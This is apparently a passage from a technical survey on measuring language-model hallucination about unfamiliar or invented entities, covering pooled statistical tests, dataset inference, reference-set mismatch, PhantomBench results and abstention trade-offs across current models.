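Suppose confidence averages 0.70 for known entities and 0.65 for strangers, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both groups. The gap δ is 0.05 and the standard deviation σ is 0.3. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, then

AUROC for one answer = Φ(δ ÷ (σ√2)) = Φ(0.118) ≈ 0.55

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two groups overlap almost completely, so one score says very little.

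The average of n independent scores has a standard error of only σ/√n. Put a threshold halfway between the two averages and classify a batch as strangers if its average falls below it. For an error rate of 5% on each side, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard errors from both averages. Writing z₁ and z₂ for these two distances gives

n = ((z₁ + z₂)σ/δ)² = ((1.645 + 1.645) × 0.3/0.05)² ≈ 390

With 390 queries, the standard error is about 0.015, less than a third of the gap. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps, again with a standard deviation of 0.3.

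| Gap in average confidence | AUROC for one answer | Queries for 5% error on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.52 | about 2,400 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | about 390 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | about 97 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | about 11 |

These figures assume the tester knows the average for known entities exactly. If that average is estimated from a reference set of the same size as the batch, the variance of the difference doubles, and the tester needs about 780 queries in each set to detect a gap of 0.05.

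Detection takes many more queries when a batch mixes entities absent from the training data with known ones. If only 30% of the entities are absent, the batch's average moves by 0.015 instead of 0.05. The required number of queries grows with the inverse square of that share, to about 4,300.

### What the average hides

Suppose the model gives every known entity a confidence of 0.9. Strangers with an average of 0.6 could have very different individual scores.

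| Scores of strangers | Average | AUROC against known entities | Strangers a threshold can catch without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.00 | all |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | half |

Comparing averages gives the same result in both cases, but the tester can sort every individual answer only when all strangers score 0.6.

Comparing averages can also miss a difference. If half the unknown entities score 0.8 and half score 1.0, their average is 0.9, which could match the average for known entities. A test that compares whole distributions, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, would detect the difference.

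Real scores may also differ in more than their average. Villani and colleagues subtracted each group's average token entropy from the scores of hallucinated and faithful responses. The distributions then differed significantly in all 80 experiments, compared with 72 before the subtraction. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most tokens in both groups have an entropy near zero, subtracting two different averages separates those clusters and creates a difference that was not there before.

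Refusals can also hide unknown entities. If the model declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 0.5, the unknown entities at 0.3 get no answer and only those at 0.9 do. The answers then look like answers about known entities, and only the number of refusals reveals the difference. This matters because models refuse at very different rates. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models recommend software packages that do not exist. The share of requests that produced no usable code ranged from 1.27% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 31.51% for GPT-5.4-mini at its lowest reasoning setting. A tester should therefore compare refusal rates as well as confidence.

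### A batch of claims under the memory-optimal scores

The difference between testing one claim and testing many is especially sharp under the theory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. In that theory, every fact scores x*, a fraction q* of non-facts also scores x*, and the rest of the non-facts score 0.

Now take m false claims about strangers, chosen independently and at random. Each has probability q* of scoring x*, so

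probability that the whole batch passes as known = q* × q* × … × q* = q*^m

With two bits of memory per fact, q* is 0.25. A false claim passes a quarter of the time, but ten false claims all pass with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Facts never score 0, so a single 0 shows that at least one claim in the batch is false.

A model uses log₂(1/q*) bits of memory per fact to separate facts from non-facts, so the probability of passing is 2^(−m × bits per fact). Each claim therefore adds exactly as many bits of evidence to the test as the model uses per fact. Ten claims at two bits each give a probability of 2⁻²⁰.

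A batch that mixes true and false claims is more likely to pass. If a share s of the claims are false, all m claims pass with probability (1 − s(1 − q*))^m. With s at 30%, ten claims all pass about 8% of the time. In a batch of 1,000 such claims, about 225 score 0 and 775 score x*. Dividing the 22.5% of zeros by 1 − q* gives the correct share of 30%, but it doesn't identify the roughly 75 false claims among the 775.

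The derivation also requires the tester to fix the claims before the model scores them. A model that chooses its own answer can search for one that passes. With k possible answers about each stranger, the chance that at least one scores x* is 1 − (1 − q*)^k. For ten possible answers, this chance is 94%, so a batch of ten strangers passes 56% of the time. With 365 possible birthdays, at least one is practically certain to pass. The one-in-a-million figure therefore applies to checking claims from elsewhere, but not to the best answers a model can find for ten strangers.

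Even for fixed claims, the figure holds only in the ideal case. When scores spread out, as some did in the paper's experiments, a low score is evidence against a batch, but not proof.

### Estimating the share of strangers

A small p-value suggests that a batch contains strangers, but not how many. If the tester has average scores for both known entities and strangers, a simple formula gives an estimate:

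share of strangers = (known average − batch average) ÷ (known average − stranger average)

With reference averages of 0.90 and 0.60 and a batch average of 0.81, the estimate is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

The error bar depends on the size of the batch. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.2, the mixture's standard deviation is about 0.24, because the groups have different averages. With 400 independent queries, the batch average has a standard error of about 0.012. Dividing by the gap of 0.30 gives a standard error of 4 percentage points for the share, and a 95% interval of 22% to 38%. If the reference averages also come from 400 entities each, the interval widens to 21% to 39%.

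A more efficient method uses the whole distribution of scores. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used one to estimate how much of the text in scientific peer reviews came from language models. They treated a collection of texts as a mixture

(1 − α)P + αQ

where P is the distribution of human-written text, Q is the distribution of AI-generated text and α is the unknown AI share. They estimated P and Q from reviews of known origin, using the frequencies of adjectives such as "commendable". Then they chose the α that made the new texts most probable, without classifying any individual text.

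Before applying the method, they tested it on mixtures with a known share of AI text. Its error was 3.4 times smaller than that of existing detectors on familiar kinds of text and 4.6 times smaller on unfamiliar kinds. They estimated that language models had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for the AI conference ICLR 2024 and 16.9% in reviews for EMNLP 2023. To apply the method to entities absent from training data, a tester would let P and Q be the distributions of confidence for known entities and absent ones. The tester can run the same check by mixing reference entities of both kinds in known proportions.

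Another option is to count what a detector flags and correct for its mistakes. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) does this for answers to 51,133 queries in 30 languages. It multiplies the number of flagged tokens by the detector's precision to remove false alarms, then divides by its recall to account for the hallucinations it missed.

This correction is risky when the new batch has a different share of hallucinations from the test data. The earlier detector flags 70% of hallucinations and 10% of correct answers, so its precision is 87.5% on test data that is half hallucinations. On a batch with 5% hallucinations, it flags 13% of answers, and the correction gives 13% × 0.875/0.70, or about 16%, more than three times the true share. Using the two flagging rates instead gives (13% − 10%) ÷ (70% − 10%), which is exactly 5%. This is the same formula as for averages, with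 a flag as the score.

### The same answer for different strangers

Confidence is not the only thing to compare across a batch. If a model knows nothing about the individuals, it may give many of them the same answer. A tester can check for this by counting pairs of entities with matching answers. For m people whose attributes follow the base rates q(v),

expected matching pairs = m(m − 1)/2 × Σ q(v)²

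Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, so with 800 equally common birthplaces the formula gives about 1.5 expected matches. If a model names Lima for ten of the 50 people, those ten alone produce 45 matches. The tester can get a p-value by drawing 50 birthplaces from the base rates many times and counting how often the matches reach the observed number.

Such a result shows that the answers depend too little on the names, but it doesn't show that the model is overconfident. A well-calibrated model that always gives its best guess would name the most common city for every person it doesn't know, perhaps with only 1% confidence.

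The test is much more informative if it also uses the model's confidence. If the model gives Lima a probability of 90% for each of the ten people, its answers imply that about nine of the 50 were born there, whereas the base rates predict 0.06. The tester can therefore detect overconfidence without knowing where any of the 50 was born, as long as the batch does not come from a source that favours Lima.

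Different answers do not show that the model has information about the people. In the key-value memory described earlier, each unfamiliar name can match a different stored person and so produce a different wrong city. Sampling cities from the base rates would also give a normal number of matching answers.

Agreement between models doesn't prove knowledge either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* measures the overlap between two models' lists of invented package names by dividing the number of names on both lists by the number on at least one. Any name on both lists is one that both models produced for a package that doesn't exist.

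### Dataset inference

Researchers trying to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text have faced nearly the same problem. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) showed that a leading test for single texts had an AUROC of about 0.5 on Wikipedia text when the training and unseen texts came from the same distribution. They therefore pooled many texts into one test.

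Suppose an author who has unpublished drafts suspects that a company trained a model on their published chapters. The method computes 52 scores for each text, most of them based on how well the model predicts it. It uses half of the chapters and half of the drafts to learn which scores separate the two sets, and combines those scores. It then uses a t-test to compare the average combined score of the remaining chapters with that of the remaining drafts.

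Maini and colleagues tried this with Pythia models on 20 parts of the Pile, a public training corpus. The test distinguished training texts from held-out texts in all 20, at a p-value below 0.1. Around 100 texts were enough for more than half of the parts, and 1,000 for all of them. When they compared two sets of held-out texts, the test raised no false alarms.

Dataset inference compares suspect texts with texts that were not in the training data, while the procedure above compares suspect entities with entities that were. The unit also differs, since a person can appear in the training data even if a particular text about them does not. The dataset inference result supports the idea that weak signals about training data add up, but it doesn't show how large the signal is for entities.

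### When the reference set does not match

Dataset inference also shows how a batch test can go wrong. The single-text test had seemed to work on Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023. When Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with held-out ones that the model had not trained on either, the AUROC was still 0.7, because the test had been detecting the age of the articles.

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found the same weakness in pooled tests. Dataset inference was correct in 28 of 32 cases with matched texts from the Pile. They then tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on two benchmarks whose training questions were not in that data. In all six cases, dataset inference wrongly indicated that the model had trained on these questions. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest this happened because the benchmarks'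 training and test questions differed in difficulty or style. Across three detection methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

Pooling queries makes a mismatch between the batch and the reference set a bigger problem. A small mismatch hardly affects the verdict on a single query, but in a large batch it becomes statistically significant, just as a real signal does. If the people in the batch have longer or rarer names than those in the reference set, a test on several hundred queries may detect only that difference in names.

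Choosing the reference set by the model's performance creates a similar problem. If a tester keeps only people about whom the model answers correctly and confidently, a batch of obscure people will look unusual even if all of them appear in the training data.

In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) proposes a strict standard for matching. If the model had seen neither set, someone with only the text should do no better than chance at telling which set an item came from. Only random assignment before training guarantees this. The biography experiment meets the standard because the held-out people came from the same generator as the rest. Outsiders testing a commercial model can only approximate it, for example by writing new items to match the old ones.

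One workaround is to generate the reference set. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a small model to imitate the suspect texts, but warns that generation can introduce a mismatch. Zarzecki and colleagues confirmed this by training a classifier to separate real from synthetic text without using the audited model. When the generator had only 2,000 texts to learn from, the classifier recognised its output easily (AUROC 0.79 to 0.90), and the method gave 12 correct verdicts out of 32. With generators trained on nearly all the data, the AUROC fell to 0.51 to 0.57, and correct verdicts rose to 23. A tester can run the same check on entities by seeing whether a name's spelling reveals which set it belongs to.

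Statistical adjustment is another workaround, but it adds uncertainty. Braun looked for signs of training in the activations of Pythia models and subtracted an estimate of the difference due to the texts themselves. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when the test treated this correction as exact. The correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the results expected by chance, and including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. Tests that adjust confidence for the rarity of names should therefore include the uncertainty of that adjustment.

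### Estimating accuracy without labels

Related research tries to estimate what fraction of answers in a batch are right without grading any of them. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence, which works if the model is calibrated on that batch. For a batch of questions about entities absent from the training data, with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 1%, this estimate is 59 points too high.

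*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates a model's accuracy on a new batch as the share of its answers above a confidence threshold. The method sets the threshold on graded data, where it makes that share equal the model's accuracy. For example, if the model gets 97% of the graded questions right, 97% of its answers to them exceed the threshold. In the paper's experiments, mostly with image classifiers, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

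The method can fail completely for people the model doesn't know. Suppose the graded questions are about people it does know, and the resulting threshold is 0.5. If every answer about an unknown person scores 0.6, all of them exceed the threshold, and the method estimates 100% accuracy even if every one is wrong.

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid such failures in general. The same inputs and confidence scores are compatible with different correct answers, so any estimate depends on an assumption about how the new data differs from the old. For example, the questions in a batch with an average confidence of 60% might be about people the model knows but is unsure of, and 60% of its answers might be right. The same scores could also come from questions about people absent from the training data, with 1% of the answers right.

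Other methods learn to predict accuracy from many earlier datasets. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, trained a second model to predict accuracy from the full distribution of confidence scores on a dataset. On average, its estimates were as good as grading 40 answers per task, though no method they tried was reliable in every setting. This saves little grading when overconfidence is extreme, because 40 graded answers about strangers would already expose a gap of 59 points, without assuming that questions about strangers resemble the earlier datasets. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes another learned method, which predicts accuracy from differences between a model's behaviour on its training set and on the new data, but outsiders rarely have a commercial language model's training set.

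Ranking batches by accuracy is easier than estimating the accuracy of each. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) used language models to predict the errors of text classifiers in 15 domains. Rankings were more reliable when the domains differed more in accuracy and when the predicted errors matched the real ones. The very large difference in accuracy between people in the training data and people absent from it should therefore make ranking more reliable, but a predictor based on confidence misses confident hallucinations.

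*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents a method for estimating the hallucination rate on tasks where the prompt contains worked examples. The method uses only the model's own generated questions, responses and probabilities. It assumes that the model's predictions behave like those of a consistent statistical model that updates on the examples. A model with unwarranted confidence about unfamiliar entities breaks this assumption, so the method would probably underestimate its hallucination rate.

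### When strangers' scores shift

Estimating the share of strangers depends on a similar assumption, that real strangers score like those in the reference set. Suppose confidence averages 0.90 for known entities and 0.60 for the invented names in the reference set, but 0.75 for real strangers because their names are more informative. If a batch averages 0.81, then 60% of it are strangers (0.09/0.15), but the tester would estimate 30% (0.09/0.30). The error bar of about 8 points would not account for this mistake.

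The permutation test avoids this problem because it doesn't use scores from strangers. But it has no power if the model is as confident about strangers as about known people, however many queries the tester makes.

Mistakes in the reference set for known entities are easier to bound. Villani and colleagues show that if hallucinations make up a share γ of the reference data, the resulting distribution is off by at most γ at any point, apart from sampling error. With 5% contamination, the share of scores below any threshold is wrong by at most 5 percentage points. That error is tolerable if the real difference is 30 points but not if it is 3.

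### Dependent queries

The sample sizes above count independent queries. Ten questions about one stranger provide less information than one question about each of ten strangers, because the model's confidence about a single person tends to be similar across questions. If k queries concern each person and their scores have a correlation of r, then

effective number of queries = total queries ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

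If a test asks ten questions about each of 39 people, and scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.5, the 390 queries carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. Shuffling individual scores would make the p-value far too small. The tester should average the scores for each person first, or keep each person's scores together in every shuffle. Scores for people who share a surname or come from the same source can be dependent too.

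Repeating the analysis does not create new data either. Maini and colleagues ran their test on ten random splits of the same texts and combined the p-values as

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

The combined p-value is never smaller than the largest of the ten, so reusing the texts can't make a weak result look strong. For example, ten p-values of 0.02 combine to 0.18. However, the combined test can miss real differences.

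Small batches also need a suitable statistical test. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) uses a t-test for collections with more than 30 scores and the rank-based Mann–Whitney test for single documents with fewer.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Dataset inference needs the model's loss on each text, and many batch tests need token probabilities, which some companies do not provide. The tester can instead ask each question twice and record whether the two answers agree. One pair of answers is weak evidence about one person, but the rate of agreement across a batch is easy to measure. If the answers agree for 85% of known people and 70% of unknown people, about 80 people are enough to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5% each, provided that the tester has an accurate estimate of the rate for known people.

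*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of data to train a predictor of how consistently a model answers. It pools yes-or-no records of whether two answers agree across many questions, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of consistency for any single question. In 36 combinations of models and datasets, the predicted confidence tracked accuracy. But agreement misses confident errors, since if a model gives an arbitrary date 90% probability, two samples will agree at least 81% of the time.

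### No verdict on a single answer

Suppose a tester has matched the reference set perfectly and asked 1,000 independent questions, 700 about known people and 300 about strangers. As in the earlier example, known people score 0.9, and the strangers are evenly divided between 0.9 and 0.3. The 150 answers at 0.3 are all about strangers. Since the tester knows that half of all strangers score 0.3, they can infer that about 150 of the 850 answers at 0.9 are also about strangers.

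Each of those 850 answers has an 18% chance of being about someone absent from the training data, and asking about more people would not change that. The risk may still be high enough to justify checking every answer against an outside source or withholding the whole batch.

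## Tests on real models with invented entities

Some batch tests need scores for entities that a model certainly never saw, and invented names are the easiest way to get them. Any specific answer about an invented name is unsupported, so a tester can measure the hallucination rate without an answer key:

hallucination rate = replies that do not abstain ÷ all replies

This is a population-level measure and, like SyntHal's rates, it doesn't measure confidence. If a model gives specific answers about 20% of 1,200 independent invented names, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points.

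### How PhantomBench builds its questions

Jung and Gonen generated the 62,411 names in PhantomBench from 17 lists of real names. For events, creative works and places, they counted the two- and three-word sequences in each list, then used frequent sequences as patterns and completed them with rarer ones. For example, they combined "Methods in", which is frequent among conferences, with "Intelligent Human" to invent the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". They used each pattern up to 20 times, so the names are not fully independent and the margin of error above is somewhat too small for these names.

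To invent medical, scientific and legal terms, Jung and Gonen replaced half of the words in real ones. Some replacements were real words and others were blends. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", with "entermolecule" formed from "enteric" and "macromolecule". PhantomBench has 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. Jung and Gonen left people out to avoid privacy problems, so the benchmark offers no direct evidence about invented people, the case in the biography experiment.

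After discarding every name that appeared in the 2.3-trillion-token corpus, they asked four main kinds of question: whether the thing exists, what it means, when it happened or began, and where. The last three usually presume that it exists.

### What counts as abstaining

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each reply was an abstention. To check its judgments, Jung and Gonen had four people label 120 replies. They left out one person at a time and tested whether the judge agreed with the other three about as well as that person did, allowing it to do slightly worse because machine labels are cheaper. The judge passed all four comparisons. However, it also graded its own answers to the benchmark, and 120 replies are too few to rule out a small bias in its favour.

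The judge counts a reply as an abstention if it says the name is unfamiliar, asks for context, suggests that the user meant something else, or guesses at a meaning from the parts of the name while making clear that this is a guess. SyntHal counts a hedged guess as a hallucination, so rates from the two tests are not comparable. In a finer analysis, Jung and Gonen also class a reply as an abstention if it treats the thing as real but declines to give the requested attribute, for example by saying that the thing has no particular release date. Such a reply would still mislead a user about whether the thing exists.

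An abstention can also contain inventions, which the hallucination rate does not count. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-documented event had that name, but then described a derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found specific claims about related things in 23, of which 11 contained false or invented information. Those 11 are 17% of all the abstentions, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 28%.

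### Results by type of question

Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered all the questions. On average, they gave unsupported information in 16.2% of replies about whether something exists, 22.0% about dates, 28.7% about places and 33.4% about meaning. These averages weight the 17 lists equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as 28,347 medical terms from the largest list.

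The rate also varied widely between models. Averaged over the four kinds of question, it was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Without Gemma 3, the average across models falls to 10.2% for existence questions and 22.8% for meaning questions. The older Gemma 2 9B had a rate of only about 16.5%, so a newer model is not necessarily better.

Jung and Gonen conclude that models fabricate more readily when a question presumes that the thing exists. The pattern is clear in most of the models, but Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted that invented things existed in 10.0% of replies and made up a date in only 1.4%. The questions also differ in ways other than presumption. "No" is an easy answer to a yes-or-no question, while an explanation of a term can be vague enough to seem safe. Questions about a term's etymology, uses or relation to other terms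 also produced more hallucinations than questions about dates and places, and Jung and Gonen suggest this is because more answers to them sound plausible. To isolate the effect of presumption, a tester could ask for the same attribute with and without it, as in "Where did it take place?" and "Where, if it happened at all, did it take place?"

### Size, reasoning and specialisation

More models answered questions about a smaller set of 1,200 invented entities, 100 from each of 12 categories. The table gives hallucination rates for some of these models.

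| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48% | 86% | 77% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 15% | 67% | 48% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 34% | 37% | 40% |
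| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen 3 family, rates mostly fell as size increased from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. The larger Llama model also invented more than the smaller one. According to the memory theory described earlier, a model with more memory per fact should accept fewer non-facts. The largest models don't fit that prediction, but the test is a weak check on the theory because it measures whether a model answers after chat training, which depends on both what the model has stored and how its developer taught it to abstain.

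GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model, rarely accepted that an invented entity existed when asked directly, but it named a place for 80% of them. It could have used whatever led it to answer "no" to abstain from naming places. However, it may lean towards "no" whenever it is asked whether an obscure thing exists, which would produce a low acceptance rate without any ability to recognise invented names.

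The reasoning models as a group had high rates on questions about meaning, dates and places. They also differ from the other models in size, developer and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Jung and Gonen note that AbstentionBench, a collection of many kinds of unanswerable question, found that fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining.

It is unclear whether more reasoning helped GPT-OSS. On questions about places, its rate of invented answers fell from 80% at the low reasoning setting to 68% at the medium one, but the medium rate covers only the 51.5% of replies that it finished before running out of tokens. The overall rate at the medium setting would have been 35% if the model had abstained on all the unfinished questions and 83% if it had invented an answer to each, so the medium setting could be better or slightly worse than the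 low one. At the high setting, the model finished fewer than 5% of its replies to questions about meaning, dates and places.

Specialist training had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, the rate was 47% for MedGemma 4B and 90% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B. BioMistral did worse than the Mistral model it was based on, at 76% against 67%. On invented legal terms, SaulLM had a rate of 90%, compared with 64% for its base model. These results give doctors and lawyers little reason to rely on a specialist model to notice a term that doesn't exist.

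### Abstaining selectively

A model that refuses every question never hallucinates, so a test also has to report how often the model answers questions about entities it knows. In the following example, which uses made-up figures, two models answer questions about 1,000 invented entities and 1,000 well-known real ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about invented entities | 8% | 20% |
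| Answers about well-known entities | 60% | 98% |
| Difference | 52 points | 78 points |
| AUROC of the decision to answer | 0.76 | 0.89 |

An answer or refusal from Model A is a poorer guide to whether an entity is real than one from Model B, even though Model A looks better in the first row. If 10% of users' questions concern unfamiliar entities, and the models respond to these as they do to invented ones, about 80% of Model A's refusals would be on questions about familiar entities, compared with about 18% of Model B's.

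Model A might simply be more cautious, with an equally good sense of what it knows. To compare the models at the same level of caution, suppose that each has an internal familiarity score and answers when the score is above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for invented and well-known entities. Then the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

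z(share of well-known entities answered) − z(share of invented entities answered)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. The distance is 1.66 for Model A and 2.90 for Model B. If Model B raised its threshold until it answered only 8% of questions about invented entities, it would still answer about 93% of those about well-known ones. Model B is therefore better at telling them apart, and its higher hallucination rate comes from a lower threshold.

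Jung and Gonen made a similar comparison using real concepts that appear at least 500 times in their corpus. Most models abstained more on invented concepts than on common ones, so they distinguished the two to some extent. But the three models that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more than the others on common ones. Their low hallucination rate may therefore come partly from a general tendency to abstain.

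Some abstentions on common concepts are appropriate, though. A scientific term may have no place of discovery, and a model is right to point this out. Jung and Gonen found that when models abstained on common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept was real but declined to give the attribute. Counting every abstention on a real concept as excessive caution would understate how selective the models are.

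*KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on real entities, gives an example of abstention that did not reduce coverage. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the entity in 38.8% of cases. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, so Llama must have abstained in about 31% and Gemma in less than 3%. Compared with Gemma, Llama gave more refusals in place of wrong answers and just as many matching descriptions, although the two models may have known different entities.

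Other models in the same test declined often, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, at about 49% each, and GPT-OSS-20B, at 56%. Yet GPT-OSS-20B freely supplied places and dates for the invented entities in PhantomBench. The two tests use different questions and instructions, so a model's abstention rate in one test does not reliably predict its rate in another.

### Checking that a name is absent

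For most models in PhantomBench, the corpus search is only indirect evidence that a name is new to the model. OLMo-7B is an exception because its pre-training corpus, Dolma v1.7, is the one Jung and Gonen searched. A name with no match there was therefore missing, in that exact form, from the model's pre-training text. This comes closest to the controlled conditions of the biography experiment. Jung and Gonen included OLMo-7B in their comparisons with real concepts for this reason.

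The corpus ends in 2023, so the search can't detect names coined later. It also misses names with a different word order. One of the benchmark's examples is "Ava Tropical depression", but a real Cyclone Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. If a model interprets the odd phrase generously and gives the date of that storm without pointing out the difference in the name, the judge may still count the reply as a hallucination.

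A few real names among the supposedly invented ones matter only for models with very low hallucination rates. If 2% of the names refer to real things that a model knows, a model that answers only about things it knows would still appear to hallucinate about 2% of the time. Llama's 1.4% rate for dates could therefore reflect errors in the benchmark as much as errors by the model, but benchmark errors could explain only a small part of Gemma 3's 77%.

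Publishing a benchmark also makes its names less suitable for later tests. Once "Battle for Wagner" appears in papers and online discussions, new models may train on text that identifies it as fake. Those models could then abstain when asked about it without handling other unfamiliar names any better. Jung and Gonen therefore publish their method as well as the names, so that testers can generate new ones. For a small set, they suggest checking each name with a web search instead of downloading a huge corpus.

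### Invented names and real unfamiliar ones

Human raters gave PhantomBench's invented entities an average specificity score of 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for rare real entities. For plausibility, the invented entities averaged 3.71 and the real ones 4.29. The plausibility difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 12 rare real entities, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

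The direction of the resulting bias is unclear. A clumsy name like "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" may be easier to reject than a real festival's name, which would make the test too easy. A generic name could also lead a model to explain the name's parts, which would make the test too hard on questions about meaning.

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented names can stand in for rare ones by comparing abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. Rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with those for real concepts that appear at most 15 times in the corpus, but only at 0.32 with those for common ones. A general tendency to abstain can't fully explain the difference, because it would raise both correlations. In most models, the forms of abstention for invented concepts were also more like those for rare concepts than those for common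 ones.

This correlation supports using invented names to predict which models and questions will produce more hallucinations about rare concepts. It doesn't show that the hallucination rates are equal, because two sets of rates can be strongly correlated even when one is much higher. The rare concepts also appeared in the corpus at least a few times, so the comparison doesn't directly cover real entities absent from a model's training data.

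Testers can find real entities that a model has not seen by choosing things newer than the model, as Ferrando and colleagues did with songs released after training. Claude Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), so the name of a festival first announced in October 2026 is real but almost certainly unseen. A test could ask the same questions about new, invented and familiar festivals. If the model answered equally often about the new and invented ones, invented names would be a good substitute for real unseen names, at least for festivals. The questions should not mention a recent date, because the model could abstain for that reason without recognising that the name is unfamiliar.

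### What current models' scores measure

The most recent proprietary models in PhantomBench are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Public results for newer models mostly come from tests on real facts.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, is one such test. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer costs nothing. Its hallucination rate has a different denominator from PhantomBench's:

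hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The table gives results for two leading models. The published scores imply the shares of right and wrong answers for Gemini 4 Carbon, and the share of wrong answers and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1.

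| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | about 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | about 5% | 22% |
| Partial or not attempted | about 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly but guesses far more often when it lacks the answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, Fable is the more useful model only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.54 points.

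The best net scores have risen a great deal since Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, when the top models scored only slightly above 0. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra led an earlier edition of the ranking with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. The current version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

A low hallucination rate alone is as uninformative here as in a test with invented names. The lowest rate in that earlier edition was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a rate by declining nearly every question it would get wrong, whether or not it can answer many others. In the current version, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon.

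Anthropic ran the public questions from AA-Omniscience on Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions. Without web search, it had a net score of 57 on the same scale. It abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, but the two models' net scores were within each other's margin of error. Two models can therefore have similar net scores even if one guesses more readily.

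OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different kind of test. OpenAI reran conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported factual errors, then measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they are prone to hallucination, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Headline figures, such as the fall from 12.2% to 4.2% that The Next Web (2026) reported for Astra, mean little unless the reader knows which questions were asked.

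The hallucination sections of the two companies' cards don't report any tests with invented entities. AA-Omniscience can ask for an obscure fact about a famous company, which tests a gap in knowledge about an entity the model has seen. The errors in the ChatGPT conversations have many different causes. HalluLens does include questions about invented entities, and AbstentionBench covers a much wider range of questions that a model shouldn't answer. The scores for Fable 5.1, Gemini 4 and Astra can't be converted into a hallucination rate for entities absent from the training data, because the published results don't separate those entities from the rest.

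### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web before answering. Jung and Gonen noticed that this often helps the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude abstain when asked about invented concepts, probably because the search finds no matches. A search with no matches is evidence about the particular name, which batch statistics can't supply.

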